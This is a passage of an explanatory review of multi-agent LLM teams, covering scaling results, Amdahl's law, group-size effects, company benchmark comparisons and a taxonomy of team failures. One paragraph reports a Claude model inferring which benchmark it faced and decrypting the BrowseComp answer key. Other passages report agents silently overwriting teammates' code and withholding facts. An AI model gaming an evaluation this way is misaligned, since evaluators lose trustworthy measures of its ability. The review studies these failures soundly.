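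### Many tools and a modest equation

Kim and colleagues also conclude that using a team hurts performance more when a task involves many tools. They define a system's efficiency as its success rate divided by the ratio of its turns to a single agent's. Single agents score 0.466 and hybrid teams 0.074. In their equation, the product of efficiency and the number of tools has a coefficient of −0.096, which they interpret as a penalty on inefficient teams.

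The negative coefficient fits the opposite conclusion better, because it means that efficiency helps less as the number of tools grows, and the single agent is the most efficient arrangement. The raw scores don't show a clear penalty either. Decentralized teams gained 3.5 points on Workbench, which has the most tools (16), and the largest losses were on PlanCraft, which has only four. The coefficient was also not significant after the correction for having just six benchmarks.

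The full equation predicts only moderately well. Its cross-validated R², the share of variation it explains in configurations left out of the fitting, is 0.373. A much simpler version, using only the model's ability, the number of tools and the number of agents, reaches 0.360, so the extra terms add little. Of the four equations the researchers compared, the full one also has the highest AIC, a score that penalises unnecessary terms. They say its AIC is the best, but lower values are better.

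The equation fit better in the early version, with an R² of 0.513 on four benchmarks. Replacing the general ability score with each model's average single-agent score on the six benchmarks raises the later version's R² to 0.413. The journal abstract keeps the later figures, including the claim that the equation predicts the best arrangement for 87% of held-out configurations, but those configurations come from benchmarks that were also used to fit it. Kim and colleagues call the threshold "a practical selection rule rather than a universal scaling principle" in the journal version.

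For three newer models on BrowseComp-Plus (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash), the equation predicted that hybrid teams would do best, with 56% success. Hybrid teams scored between 39% and 44%, and another kind of team beat them with each model. The 45% rule was more accurate. The two Gemini models scored 36% and 34% alone, and each gained 14 points with its best team, while GPT-5.2 scored 45% alone and gained three points.

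### What the 17-fold error figure measures

According to the blog account, independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times and centralized teams 4.4 times. Kim and colleagues estimate these figures from the tokens in records of the agents' work. The figures measure the extra computation that coordination failures cause, not the rate of failure.

For failed tasks, the relevant ratio is the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's. Across the four original benchmarks, independent teams succeeded 37.0% of the time and single agents 46.6%, so their failure rates were 63.0% and 53.4%, a ratio of about 1.2. Even if the team failed every task, the ratio would be only 1.9 (100/53.4). The researchers give a range of about 1.1 to 1.3.

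The 17.2 figure is also a poor guide to success. In the equation, error amplification was not a significant predictor by itself (p = 0.66) or in combination with the number of tools. It was significant only in combination with the single-agent score. The independent teams didn't vote, so the figure doesn't apply to teams that do.

### Long sequences can be worth dividing

PlanCraft shows that dividing a short sequence of steps among agents wastes effort. But a long sequence fills a single agent's context, and the agent may make more mistakes as the context fills. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) weighs the risk of these mistakes against the information lost when one agent hands over to another.

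In the simplest version of their model, every step adds k tokens to the context, and every token in the context adds λ to the risk of failure at a step. They express risk as a negative logarithm of the chance of success, so that risks add up across steps. If a new agent takes over after each step, it starts from a summary of s tokens, and each handoff adds a risk of h. At step t, the single agent carries k(t − 1) − s more tokens than the new agent would. Adding up the extra risk over L steps and subtracting the cost of L − 1 handoffs gives the team's advantage:

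(L − 1)(λkL/2 − λs − h).

Dividing the task therefore pays when

L > 2(h + λs) / (λk).

With illustrative values of k = 400, s = 300, λ = 0.000005 and h = 0.02, the right-hand side is 21.5, so a team is better from 22 steps onwards. If a longer context does no harm, which is the case Tran and Kiela's theorem describes, λ is zero and handoffs bring a loss and no gain.

Anchan and Sen tested the idea by having gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, keep a running balance through a list of transactions. Some entries cancelled or released an earlier amount and identified it only by number, so handoff notes had to preserve that amount and its number. Using separate measurements of long contexts and handoffs, they predicted that agents handling five transactions each would overtake a single agent at ten transactions. The team won at 20, 50 and 100 transactions, each time with a success rate within nine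 percentage points of the prediction. They did not test lists of fewer than ten transactions, where they predicted the single agent would win. Because the agents worked one after another, the benefit came from fresh contexts, which software could also provide by clearing a single agent's context between stages.

Many practical tasks mix independent and sequential work. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026) gives the example of tax on cross-border sales, where agents can look up several facts in parallel but the final decision depends on all of them. Results can depend heavily on how well the division of work among agents matches the structure of the task. Anchan and Sen describe a test by Jwalapuram and colleagues in which investors' transactions were buried in long price tables. The investors are independent of one another, but each investor's transactions form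 a sequence. With GPT-5, an expert-designed team with separate agents for each investor scored 96.5 and cost $555, while majority voting scored 57.0 and cost $478. Frameworks that designed their teams automatically gained at most 6.6 points, at roughly two to five times the cost.

The results also depend on the underlying model. The expert's design raised GPT-4o's score only from 22.1 to 22.6, probably because GPT-4o made too many mistakes even in a short context. In *WybeCoder*, dividing the programs and proofs into subgoals worked better than using sequential agents for Gemini 3, but worse for GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

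## How much does each extra agent add?

The first few agents on a team usually add the most, and later ones can add nothing or make the result worse. In a 2026 study of coding teams, agents with fixed assignments finished somewhat faster than one agent, while agents that chose their own tasks typically took longer than one agent. How much another agent helps depends mainly on how much of the work can run in parallel and how well the team prevents its members from interfering with one another's work.

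### A growth curve from 2024

Neural networks tend to improve predictably as they get larger. In *Scaling Large Language Model-based Multi-Agent Collaboration*, Qian, Xie and colleagues (2024) looked for a similar pattern in teams of GPT-3.5 agents. Their system, MacNet, arranges agents in a network. The agent at each node improves a draft, and a critic agent on each link tells the next node's agent what to change. The researchers repeatedly doubled the number of nodes, from 1 to 64. When every pair of nodes is linked, 64 nodes need 2,016 critics, for a total of 2,080 agents.

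They averaged quality scores from exam questions, short programs, whole programs and sentence writing. As the networks grew, the average rose slowly, then quickly, then levelled off. For n nodes, they fitted a logistic curve:

Q(n) = γ / (1 + e^(−β(log n − α))) + δ.

Here δ is the lower level, γ the total gain, β the steepness of the rise and α its midpoint. The curve depends on log n, so each doubling of the number of nodes moves the same distance along its horizontal axis. If going from 8 nodes to 16 adds four points and going from 16 to 32 adds another four, each new node adds an average of half a point in the first doubling and a quarter of a point in the second. Most networks levelled off at about 100 agents, and the researchers suggest 16 nodes as a reasonable size.

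The evidence for this particular curve is weak because the curve has four adjustable parameters for each network shape and the tests covered only seven sizes. The drafts also grew 7.5 times longer between 1 and 16 nodes, which raises scores on measures that favour length. In MacNet's favour, majority voting with the same number of model calls gained only 0.9% and stopped improving at about eight agents.

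With about four nodes, the best network averaged 0.65 across four benchmarks, while a single model reasoning step by step averaged 0.58. The network's lead came entirely from the exam questions, on which the single model scored only 0.35. On the other three benchmarks, the single model was slightly ahead, at about 0.65 to 0.64. *Cognitive Cells* describes the later evidence on team size as mixed.

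### Amdahl's law

An extra agent can also be worth having because it saves time. Computer engineers have a formula for this, which Gene Amdahl proposed in 1967 for machines with several processors. If a share p of the work can run in parallel and the rest cannot, the greatest possible speedup with N workers is

S(N) = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/N).

Take a job that needs 100 minutes from one agent, 90 of which can run in parallel. Five agents finish the parallel part in 18 minutes, but the other 10 minutes remain, so the job takes 28 minutes and the speedup is about 3.6. The formula gives these limits:

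| Agents | 90% parallel | 50% parallel | 20% parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.82 | 1.33 | 1.11 |
| 3 | 2.50 | 1.50 | 1.15 |
| 4 | 3.08 | 1.60 | 1.18 |
| 5 | 3.57 | 1.67 | 1.19 |
| 100 | 9.17 | 1.98 | 1.25 |

The fifth agent adds 0.49 to the speedup in the first column and about 0.01 in the last. However many agents there are, the speedup cannot exceed 10, 2 and 1.25 in the three columns, respectively. These limits assume that messages take no time and that agents never spoil one another's work.

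### Assigned tasks and self-chosen tasks

Mieczkowski and colleagues tested the law on teams of one to five copies of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash or Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each team wrote a small library of 20 Python functions, in separate files, for mathematics, sales data or drawing. Some functions formed a chain in which each one depended on the one before it. The chain had 2 functions in the most parallel version, 10 in the mixed version and 16 in the most serial.

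In the first experiment, a script assigned the functions in advance and gave the whole chain to one agent. In the second, the agents chose their own tasks and coordinated by message. These are the medians:

| | Assigned | Self-organized |
|---|---|---|
| Speedup over one agent | 1.36 | 0.88 |
| Failed tests during the work | 4 | 19 |
| Wait for the slowest agent, per round | 2.64 seconds | 1.42 seconds |

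The typical self-organized team took about 14% longer than a single agent (a speedup of 0.88). Larger self-organized teams used more tokens but were no faster than smaller ones. Assigned teams did better, but on serial tasks they used 5.83 times as many tokens as one agent to finish in about 12% less time (a speedup of 1.13).

The assigned teams had an advantage that real teams often lack. The script had information on every dependency, made no mistakes and used no tokens, whereas a lead agent would have to work out the plan itself. On the other hand, the 0.88 probably makes the self-organized teams look better than they were. Their runs timed out and had to be repeated 91 times, while the assigned teams needed no repeats, and the analysis left out runs that still failed. The study also measures speed better than quality, because agents declared their own tasks complete and the software did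 not check that the finished functions passed their tests.

The results fit the general pattern of Amdahl's law better than its exact numbers. On the most parallel tasks, the assigned teams' speedup was 2.19, well below the law's limit of 3.57. The true limit was higher still, because Amdahl's formula assumes that no parallel work happens during the serial part, while in this experiment one agent could work through the chain as the others wrote unrelated functions. If every function took equally long, five agents could reach speedups of 5, 2 and 1.25 on the three versions, from most to least parallel, compared with the formula's 3.57, 1.67 and 1.19.

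The figures above come from the March preprint by Mieczkowski and colleagues. They published the study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in November 2026, and they claim agreement with the laws of distributed computing more firmly in the published abstract than in the preprint.

### How teammates slow one another down

Some of the lost time comes from two agents editing the same file at once. In the first round of one Gemini run, all three agents claimed the same function, which formats numbers for a drawing. One planned to round to two decimal places and another to three. At most one version can be kept, so at least one agent's work is wasted, and that agent may go on to write code that relies on its discarded version. The software was meant to lock a file during an edit, but Mieczkowski and colleagues report that agents silently overwrote one another's work.

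An agent can also replace a teammate's file in a later round. Suppose one agent writes a function that averages a list and returns zero if the list is empty. A teammate then rewrites it so that an empty list causes an error. A variance function that relied on the zero now fails its test, even though its code has not changed.

A third kind of conflict arises when an agent starts a task before an earlier part it depends on is ready. An agent that writes the variance function before the averaging function exists has to guess how the averaging function will behave. The software stopped agents from claiming such tasks, but some wrote the code anyway. In one team of four Claude agents, a member reported for 13 rounds in a row that task 5 was blocking progress, although the code for tasks 6 to 16 was already written.

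Communication takes more work as a team grows, because the number of pairs that can exchange messages rises roughly with the square of the team's size. In the experiment, larger teams sent more messages, many of them useless. In one Gemini run, 45% of replies contributed nothing to the work, including an idle agent's offer to "stand by and cheer them on". *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) also reports that agents stalled as teams grew, in experiments where each agent served a different user.

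MacNet limits how much text agents must read by passing on only the finished draft, not the discussion behind it. The amount the final agent reads then grows in proportion to the number of nodes instead of its square. For a fully linked network of 64 nodes, the formula from Qian, Xie and colleagues implies that this agent reads about 19 times less text. However, later agents cannot see why earlier ones made their choices.

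Larger teams also spend more time waiting for their slowest agent. If each agent has a 5% chance of stalling in a given round, at least one agent stalls in 23% of rounds in a team of five and in 64% of rounds in a team of 20. When functions are assigned to agents, a stuck agent's remaining functions have to wait, but in a self-organized team a free teammate can claim them. The average wait was shorter in self-organized teams, but only by about a second per round, which did not make up for their conflicts and extra messages.

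These results agree with Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), which reports that agents cooperate efficiently when one can use another like a tool, with a clear request and a clear result, but do worse as long-term peers with no hierarchy. Agents may be able to learn to organize themselves, however. *Self-Organizing Agent Teams Learn to Reason Together* (Zou, 2026) reports that teams that learned strategies from earlier collaborations reached 66.7% accuracy on mathematics and physics benchmarks, compared with 58.7% for their strongest member using equal computation.

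### A peak at 16 agents

Extra agents can also reduce accuracy. NTT Research, a laboratory of the telecommunications company NTT, promotes this finding to executives in Shaw's *Can Adding More AI Agents Reduce Performance?* Shaw reports that performance peaked at 16 agents and that each agent beyond that "cost more and delivered less". Shaw adds that the exact number depends on the task, the model and how the agents communicated.

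*Flag Game* (Pavlova and Tanaka, 2026) describes an experiment in which agents try to identify a national flag. The software picks one of 28 flags and shows each agent a random piece that covers one-sixteenth of it. The agents then talk in random pairs. The speaker names a country and gives a one-sentence reason, and the listener remembers the last eight messages it has heard. The test of group size used only copies of GPT-4o, with about 40 games at each size from 4 to 128 agents. Accuracy was the average share of agents that named the right country at the end.

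The games ended as follows, with ranges that reflect different definitions of a consensus and a split:

| Agents | Agreed on the right country | Agreed on a wrong country | Split between countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50–53% | 26–34% | 13–24% |
| 16 | 50–53% | 0–11% | 18–45% |
| 64 | 37–42% | 0–5% | 34–55% |
| 128 | 38–41% | 0% | 57–59% |

Groups of 128 agents agreed on the correct country in about five fewer games out of 38 than groups of 16, a difference that could easily be chance. The change in how groups failed is much clearer. Small groups often agreed on a wrong country, while large ones tended to split into two camps.

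Pavlova and Tanaka attribute the split to which evidence the agents happen to receive. In one game, the agents saw pieces of the French flag and had to name the country. A piece containing blue rules out Peru, whose flag is red and white, but an agent that sees only red and white may settle on Peru. A group of four agents had too little decisive evidence, a group of 16 agreed on France, and a group of 64 split between France and Peru.

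In the researchers' mathematical model, agents with decisive pieces keep their answers and the rest copy what they hear. If a piece points decisively to the right country with probability a, the chance that none of N agents receives such a piece is (1 − a)ᴺ. With a = 0.29, roughly the value in one of their examples, this chance is 25% for 4 agents and 0.4% for 16. But adding agents also makes it more likely that at least one has a piece pointing firmly to the rival country, and agents with decisive pieces for different countries can't change each other's answers. If 16% of pieces are misleading in this way, the chance that at least one agent has one rises from 50% with 4 agents to 94% with 16.

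This account explains the splits better than the peak. If undecided agents are equally likely to copy either side, the model's average accuracy never falls as the group grows. Accuracy peaks only when the researchers make these agents slightly more likely to copy the right answer and use the mix of evidence measured in each game, and the peak then comes at 32 agents rather than 16.

Each agent's evidence also has less effect in a large group. When Pavlova and Tanaka gave one agent in a group of eight a decisive piece of the flag, accuracy rose by about 40 points on average. When they gave such a piece to the same proportion of a larger group, 16 agents out of 128, accuracy rose by about 17 points.

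A peak is more likely in this game than in most practical work because agents cannot look at another part of the flag or check an answer. The study also did not compare the groups with one agent that could see all the pieces. Accuracy depended heavily on the instructions. In a version where eight agents saw everyone's guesses, prompting them to give those guesses more weight raised accuracy from 54% to 81%. When agents talked in pairs, the strongest version of this advice led to lower accuracy than a more moderate one.

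There is little reason to expect the number 16 to hold elsewhere. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026), agents tried to agree on a shared word, and the outcome became more predictable as groups grew. NERDS (2026), a Copenhagen research group that took part in the study, reports that the group size at which the outcome became practically certain ranged from two agents to about ten thousand, depending on the model and the words.

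Results can vary widely even with the same number of agents. Lattimer, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *The New Science of Managing Agents*, arranged the same ten agents either as one group or as separate teams. The better arrangement depended on the task and scored up to 13 points higher than the other.

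## Do teams built on the strongest 2026 models beat those models alone?

In June 2025, Anthropic and Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, published opposite advice a day apart. Anthropic recommended teams of agents for research, while Cognition told developers not to build them. Results from 2026 support part of each position. In Anthropic's tests on difficult web searches, its models score three to eight percentage points higher as teams than alone, at a higher cost. On software tasks, a team can finish sooner, but there is little evidence that it produces better work than one agent with a similar budget.

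### The 2025 disagreement

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a centralized team, in which a lead agent starts three to five subagents that search in parallel. In one test, the system had to name every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. It split the work among subagents and found the answers, while a single agent searched step by step and failed.

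On Anthropic's internal research test, a team with Claude Opus 4 as lead and Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents outperformed Opus 4 alone by 90.2%. Anthropic did not publish the two scores, but this must be a relative gain unless Opus 4 alone scored below 10%. The team also used more tokens. Anthropic says agents typically use about 4 times as many tokens as a chat and teams about 15 times as many, so a team uses nearly four times as many as a single agent.

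Anthropic also analysed results on BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find on the web. Token use alone explained 80% of the variance in performance, and token use, the number of tool calls and the choice of model together explained 95%. Anthropic concluded that teams work "mainly because they help spend enough tokens to solve the problem". But the analysis does not show whether one agent could do as well with the same number of tokens. That was hard to test in 2025 because a single agent's context filled up before it could use that many.

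*Don't Build Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2025) illustrates Cognition's objection with a hypothetical request for a copy of the mobile game Flappy Bird. One subagent misunderstands its part and draws a background that looks like Super Mario Bros. Another makes a bird that moves nothing like the one in the original game. The lead agent then has to combine two pieces that don't belong together.

Giving both subagents the full request is not enough, because its meaning may depend on a long conversation and on the results of earlier tool calls. Even with all of this context, neither subagent can see what the other is doing, so they may choose clashing visual styles. Yan argued more generally that every action involves unstated decisions, and that agents working in parallel make decisions that conflict. Yan recommended using one agent in one continuous context, with a separate model to condense the history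 when the job is too long. Yan based this argument on Cognition's experience and on examples, not on an experiment.

The two companies disagreed less than their advice suggests. Anthropic itself wrote that most coding tasks suited teams poorly, and pieces of code have to work together in a way that web searches, which rarely conflict, do not. Its early research system had also run into miscommunication. When the lead agent asked for research on "the semiconductor shortage", one subagent studied the car-chip crisis of 2021 while two others duplicated each other's work on supply chains in 2025. To fix this, Anthropic had the lead agent give each subagent an objective, an output format, advice on tools and sources, and clear limits.

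### What each company has changed

By April 2026, Cognition was using teams itself. *Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2026) describes teams in which one agent writes the code and others advise it. A review agent finds an average of two bugs in each set of changes that Devin proposes, and about 58% of these bugs are severe. The review works best when the two agents share no context beforehand, an exception to Yan's earlier rule that agents should share as much as possible. Yan argues that a fresh reviewer avoids the mistakes that come with a long context and questions instructions that the coder accepted. Yan does not report how many of these bugs Devin would find if it reviewed its own work.

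Cognition also let a cheap model call a stronger one for help. This worked poorly with Cognition's own SWE-1.5 model, which often misjudged when to do so, but it worked well when Claude and GPT models called each other. For larger projects, a manager agent can now assign parts to other copies of Devin. Yan still calls unstructured groups of negotiating agents "mostly a distraction".

Anthropic has become much more willing to use teams for code. Its *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (2026) describes 16 agents that worked in parallel on shared files to write a compiler, a program that turns source code into machine instructions. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a team of 1,000 agents that reproduced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Yan cautions that projects like the compiler have a simple test of success,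 which most commercial software lacks.

### Fifty web applications

The most informative comparison on software is Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026). Vals AI, an evaluation company, had OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 build 50 web applications from written specifications. Each application needs a database, an interface and code to connect them, so agents can build the parts separately, but the parts have to work together. Other agents then tested each finished application by clicking through it in a browser. The score is the share of tests an application passed, averaged over all 50 applications.

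Each model worked alone and as the lead of a team, at both medium and maximum reasoning effort. A lead agent could run up to five subagents at once. Both models received the same short instruction to split the work into independent parts, delegate them, then combine and check the results. Each set-up built every application once.

| Model and effort | Set-up | Score | Mean cost per app | Median time |
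|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sol, medium | Single agent | 77.6% | $1.22 | 12.4 min |
| Sol, medium | Team | 84.9% | $3.07 | 11.9 min |
| Sol, maximum | Single agent | 89.0% | $4.82 | 38.4 min |
| Sol, maximum | Team | 90.4% | $8.54 | 27.6 min |
| Opus 5.5, medium | Single agent | 91.5% | $4.08 | 20.3 min |
| Opus 5.5, medium | Team | 91.2% | $9.10 | 26.6 min |
| Opus 5.5, maximum | Single agent | 89.8% | $23.77 | 74.7 min |
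| Opus 5.5, maximum | Team | 93.2% | $122 | 174.1 min |

At medium effort, Sol's team scored 7.3 points higher than the single agent (95% interval 2.3 to 12.4, p = 0.005). The team cost 2.5 times as much and took about the same time. Raising the single agent to maximum effort added 11.4 points, but it cost four times as much as running it at medium effort and took three times as long. Someone who needed the application within a quarter of an hour would therefore choose the team, though with more time they might prefer the single agent at maximum effort.

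Vals AI did not match budgets, so it did not test a single Sol agent that cost $3.07. A rough estimate from the two single-agent results puts such an agent's score at about 83.5% if the score rises in a straight line with cost, or about 85.3% if it rises by the same amount each time the cost doubles. The team's 84.9% lies between these estimates, so its advantage may come entirely from the extra spending. The team did save time, however, because a single agent with that budget would probably have needed more than 12 minutes.

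None of the other three teams differed significantly from its single agent. The team scored 1.4 points higher with Sol at maximum effort, 0.3 lower with Opus at medium effort and 3.4 higher with Opus at maximum effort. The interval for Opus at maximum effort runs from −1.4 to +8.3 points, so a useful gain is possible, but the team cost about $98 more per application. The single agents in these three pairs already scored around 90%, which left little room to improve.

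Changing the model was often a better use of money than adding agents. A single Opus agent at medium effort scored about as well as the Sol team at maximum effort, in less time and for less than half the cost. However, the Sol team at medium effort was cheaper and faster than any Opus set-up.

At medium effort, Sol did better with a team even though its single-agent score was far above the 45% at which Kim and colleagues expect teams to stop helping. This does not refute their rule, because the 45% is a share of tasks completed, while Vals AI's score gives credit for partly working applications. An application that passes 78% of its tests may still be unusable. The result does count against applying the threshold mechanically to any benchmark score.

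### Two ways to lead a team

The two lead agents had the same instruction but organised the work differently. Sol's lead agent divided the application among parallel subagents within the first few minutes and tested the combined result itself. At maximum effort, this cut the median time from 38 minutes to 28.

The Opus lead usually began by writing a shared description of how the parts would fit together. It then sent out waves of subagents, some to build and others to test. Writing down the shared decisions first is a sensible answer to Yan's objection. But each wave had to wait for the one before, and at maximum effort the team took 2.3 times as long as a single agent.

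Most of the extra cost came from resending each subagent's whole context to the model at every call. Providers charge less for this repeated text, known as cached input, but at maximum effort the Opus subagents read a median of 224 million cached tokens per application and their lead 17 million, compared with 55 million for the single agent.

### Paired scores on web research

Companies often publish benchmark scores for teams when they release a model, but comparing scores from different announcements can be misleading. Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, notes that Claude Opus 5 scored 26.9% on a test of office automation in Anthropic's figures and 50.3% in Meta's. The software around a model, its tools and its limits can all change the score. Results are more useful when one company tests the same model both alone and in a team.

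Anthropic's system cards, the technical reports that accompany its models, contain such pairs for BrowseComp. These are the results for Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, and Claude Opus 5, released in July:

| Model | Set-up | Token limit | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | Single agent | 10 million | 84.3% |
| Opus 4.8 | Five agents | 5 million (1 million each) | 85.4% |
| Opus 4.8 | Lead agent with subagents | None for the lead agent | 88.5% |
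| Opus 5 | Best single agent | Up to 10 million | 90.5% |
| Opus 5 | Ten agents | 10 million (1 million each) | 93.6% |

The single agents could spend this much because software condensed their contexts when these grew too long, much as Yan had recommended in 2025. The five-agent team's 1.1-point advantage could be due to chance, even with 1,266 questions. The 4.2-point advantage of the team with an unlimited lead agent is probably real, but that team could also spend more.

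The Opus 5 results come closest to comparing a team and a single agent with the same token budget. Ten agents with a million tokens each have the same total limit as the largest single-agent budget, and the team scored 3.1 points higher. But equal limits do not mean equal token use, and Anthropic reports that costs rose with the number of agents. With Opus 4.8, the five-agent team had half the single agent's limit, yet Anthropic says the teams used more tokens than single agents did, so the single agent must usually have stopped well before its limit.

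Teams have a clearer advantage in speed. The five-agent Opus 4.8 team took 20% of the single agent's time. With Opus 5, five agents were 5.6 times as fast as one agent with a 10-million-token limit, and ten agents were 5.9 times as fast, so doubling the team barely increased its speed. Anthropic calculates these times from token counts and tool use instead of timing the runs, so users may see smaller speedups.

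The speedup also depends on the problem. Anthropic ranked the BrowseComp problems by how often earlier Claude models had solved them. On problems that those models always solved, five Opus 4.8 agents were no faster than one. On problems they solved less than half the time, the median speedup was about threefold.

Teams of other Claude models also scored higher than single agents, but the scores don't show how much more each team spent. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 4.6 gives 74.0% for a single agent and 82.1% for a team. The scores for Claude Opus 4.6 are 83.7% for a single agent and 86.6% for a team. R&D World (2026), citing Anthropic's June system card, lists 88.0% and 93.3% for Claude Mythos 5.

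Agents on the open web sometimes find a benchmark's answers instead of solving its problems, and teams have more chances to do so. *Claude Opus 4.6 Breaks BrowseComp Benchmark by Deductive Reasoning* (2026) describes a run in which the model worked out which test it was taking and decrypted the answer key. Unintended solutions like this occurred in 0.87% of team runs and 0.24% of single-agent runs. The Sonnet and Opus 4.6 scores above already count as wrong the cases that Anthropic detected, and a difference of 0.6 percentage points is too small to explain the teams' lead anyway.

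A newer model working alone can soon match a team built on an older one. In July, Opus 5 alone scored two points higher than the best Opus 4.8 team had in May, although the test conditions were not identical.

### Rebuilding programs

Anthropic tested the same two models on ProgramBench, where agents have to write a replacement for a working program, given the program and its documentation but not its source code. Teams mainly saved time. A team of three Opus 4.8 agents reached a score of 0.6 about 1.8 times as fast as a single agent, but the team's and the single agent's scores had converged by the end of the runs. A team of five Opus 5 agents reached that 0.6 score 2.2 times as fast as one agent. The highest final score came from a lead agent that could create subagents as it worked.

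Each agent in these tests had a limit of one million tokens, so a team of five had five times the single agent's budget. In a separate test, Anthropic had a single Opus 5 agent continue its own work through five sessions of up to a million tokens each, and its score rose from 83% to 93%. The two experiments used different versions of the model and can't be compared directly, but a single agent that works through more sessions may get much of what a team gains from a larger budget.

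### Results from outside the laboratories

Tests by other organisations are smaller and give mixed results. gu-log (2026) describes an experiment by the research firm SemiAnalysis on 30 WideSearch tasks, which require collecting many facts from the web. Opus 4.6 alone scored 64.8% for $93, while a team built with Claude Code's team feature scored 53.8% for $131. Anthropic reported its largest gains on this kind of broad search, but it had designed and tuned its research system for such questions. A general-purpose team feature may not divide them as well.

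CircleCI's *One Agent vs. a Team* compared a single Opus 4.6 agent with a team of them at repairing faulty code. The code started with a quality score of about 42 out of 100. The single agent raised it to 51.9 and the team raised it to 59.3, but each had only one run, so the difference could easily be luck.

CooperBench tested which parts of a team's software matter. Two GPT-5.5 agents had to add two features to the same program, and both features had to work after the agents' code was combined. The team succeeded on 31 of 50 tasks and a single agent on 24, a difference that could be due to chance. Without a shared task list, the team succeeded on 20. Without the scratchpad the agents used to share their code, it succeeded on 15, which fits Yan's argument about agents that can't see each other's work.

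## How do agent teams fail?

Agent teams mostly fail in the same ways a single agent can. They repeat finished steps, do not recognise when to stop, ignore part of the request or approve a wrong result. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) sorted the failures in more than 1,600 runs into 14 types. The types that require a second agent, such as withholding information from a teammate, make up 4% to 13% of the failures, depending on how strictly one reads the definitions. Finding the mistake that made a particular run fail is harder than naming its type. In September 2026, a method built for this purpose found it in only about a quarter of long runs.

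### Fourteen failure modes

Six experts built the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST) by reading 150 traces, which are full logs of a team's messages and actions. The traces averaged more than 15,000 lines each. The experts named failures as they found them instead of starting from a fixed list. Then, over several rounds, three of them labelled the same traces separately, discussed their disagreements and rewrote the definitions.

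By the end, their agreement had reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88. Kappa measures how far two people agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and pₑ the rate expected by chance. If two annotators each mark a failure in 10% of traces at random, they agree 82% of the time, because they usually both leave it unmarked. A kappa of 0.88 then requires agreement on about 98% of traces.

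That agreement is very high, but these annotators had worked out the definitions together, so newcomers might agree less. In *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), four experts labelled team failures under a different scheme. Their kappa was only 0.40 when they had to spot every value the agents had made up.

Cemri and colleagues then gave the definitions and some examples to OpenAI's o1 model, whose labels matched the experts' with a kappa of 0.77. The model labelled the full collection of traces, which came from seven frameworks, including ChatDev, MetaGPT and Microsoft's Magentic-One. These are the 14 modes and their frequencies:

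| Failure mode | What happens | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| System design (all) | | 44.2% |
| Disobeying the task specification | An agent ignores a stated requirement | 11.8% |
| Disobeying the role specification | An agent steps outside its assigned role | 1.5% |
| Step repetition | An agent redoes finished work for no reason | 15.7% |
| Loss of conversation history | Recent messages drop out and the work slips back to an earlier state | 2.8% |
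| Unaware of termination conditions | An agent does not recognise that it should stop | 12.4% |
| Misalignment between agents (all) | | 32.3% |
| Conversation reset | A discussion starts again without reason and loses its progress | 2.2% |
| Failure to ask for clarification | An agent goes ahead with unclear or missing information | 6.8% |
| Task derailment | The work drifts away from the goal | 7.4% |
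| Information withholding | An agent has an important fact and does not pass it on | 0.8% |
| Ignoring another agent's input | An agent disregards a teammate's advice or results | 1.9% |
| Mismatch between reasoning and action | An agent reaches one conclusion and acts on another | 13.2% |
| Verification (all) | | 23.5% |
| Premature termination | The team stops before it has met the goal | 6.2% |
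| No or incomplete verification | Nobody checks the result, or the check leaves out something important | 8.2% |
| Incorrect verification | A check reaches the wrong verdict | 9.1% |

The percentages add up to 100, so they are shares of all recorded failures, not of runs. One run can contain several failures, and the table does not show how many runs included a repeated step. The shares also depend on which frameworks and tasks the researchers collected. An earlier version of the study gave 41.8%, 36.9% and 21.3% for the three groups, and later papers such as *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) still quote those figures.

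Some failures don't fit the list well. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applied the list to agents that estimate probabilities for prediction markets. In one case the agents drifted towards the midpoint of their estimates, a failure that matched no single mode on the list.

### Three failed runs

ChatDev begins with a discussion between a chief executive agent and its subordinate, a chief product officer agent. In some runs the product officer ended the discussion before the two had dealt with all of the user's constraints. MAST classifies this as disobeying the role specification, because the decision to end the discussion belonged to the chief executive. The remaining agents then built on a plan that the chief executive had never settled.

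In one example of information withholding, from a set of simulated phone apps called AppWorld, a supervisor agent asked a phone agent to fetch contact details and told it to log in with an email address. The phone agent read in the app's documentation that the username had to be a phone number. It didn't tell the supervisor, tried the email address anyway and got an error. The supervisor never asked what was wrong, and the task failed after several more attempts. A single agent would have had both the instruction and the documentation in its context, but the phone agent did too and still used the wrong username.

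In a third run, a user asked ChatDev for a two-player chess game that accepts moves in standard notation, such as Qd4. The reviewing agent checked that the code compiled, but did not play a game or compare the program with the rules of chess. It approved a program that ran but accepted badly formed moves.

Checkers can also reject correct answers. *MAESTRO* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which presents a suite for running and monitoring agent teams, describes a team in which one agent carries out a plan and another decides whether to revise it. In several runs the first agent found the correct answer and the second kept rejecting it until time ran out.

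### Clearer roles and an extra check

Cemri and colleagues tried to repair two of the systems without changing the underlying model. In ChatDev, they rewrote the role descriptions so that only a superior agent could end a discussion, and told the checkers to look for problems specific to the task. In a separate change, they had the agents keep revising the work until a chief technology officer agent confirmed that the team had dealt with every review comment. In AG2, a framework that grew out of AutoGen, they added a verification step to the prompt, and then tried a new team of a problem solver, a coder and a verifier.

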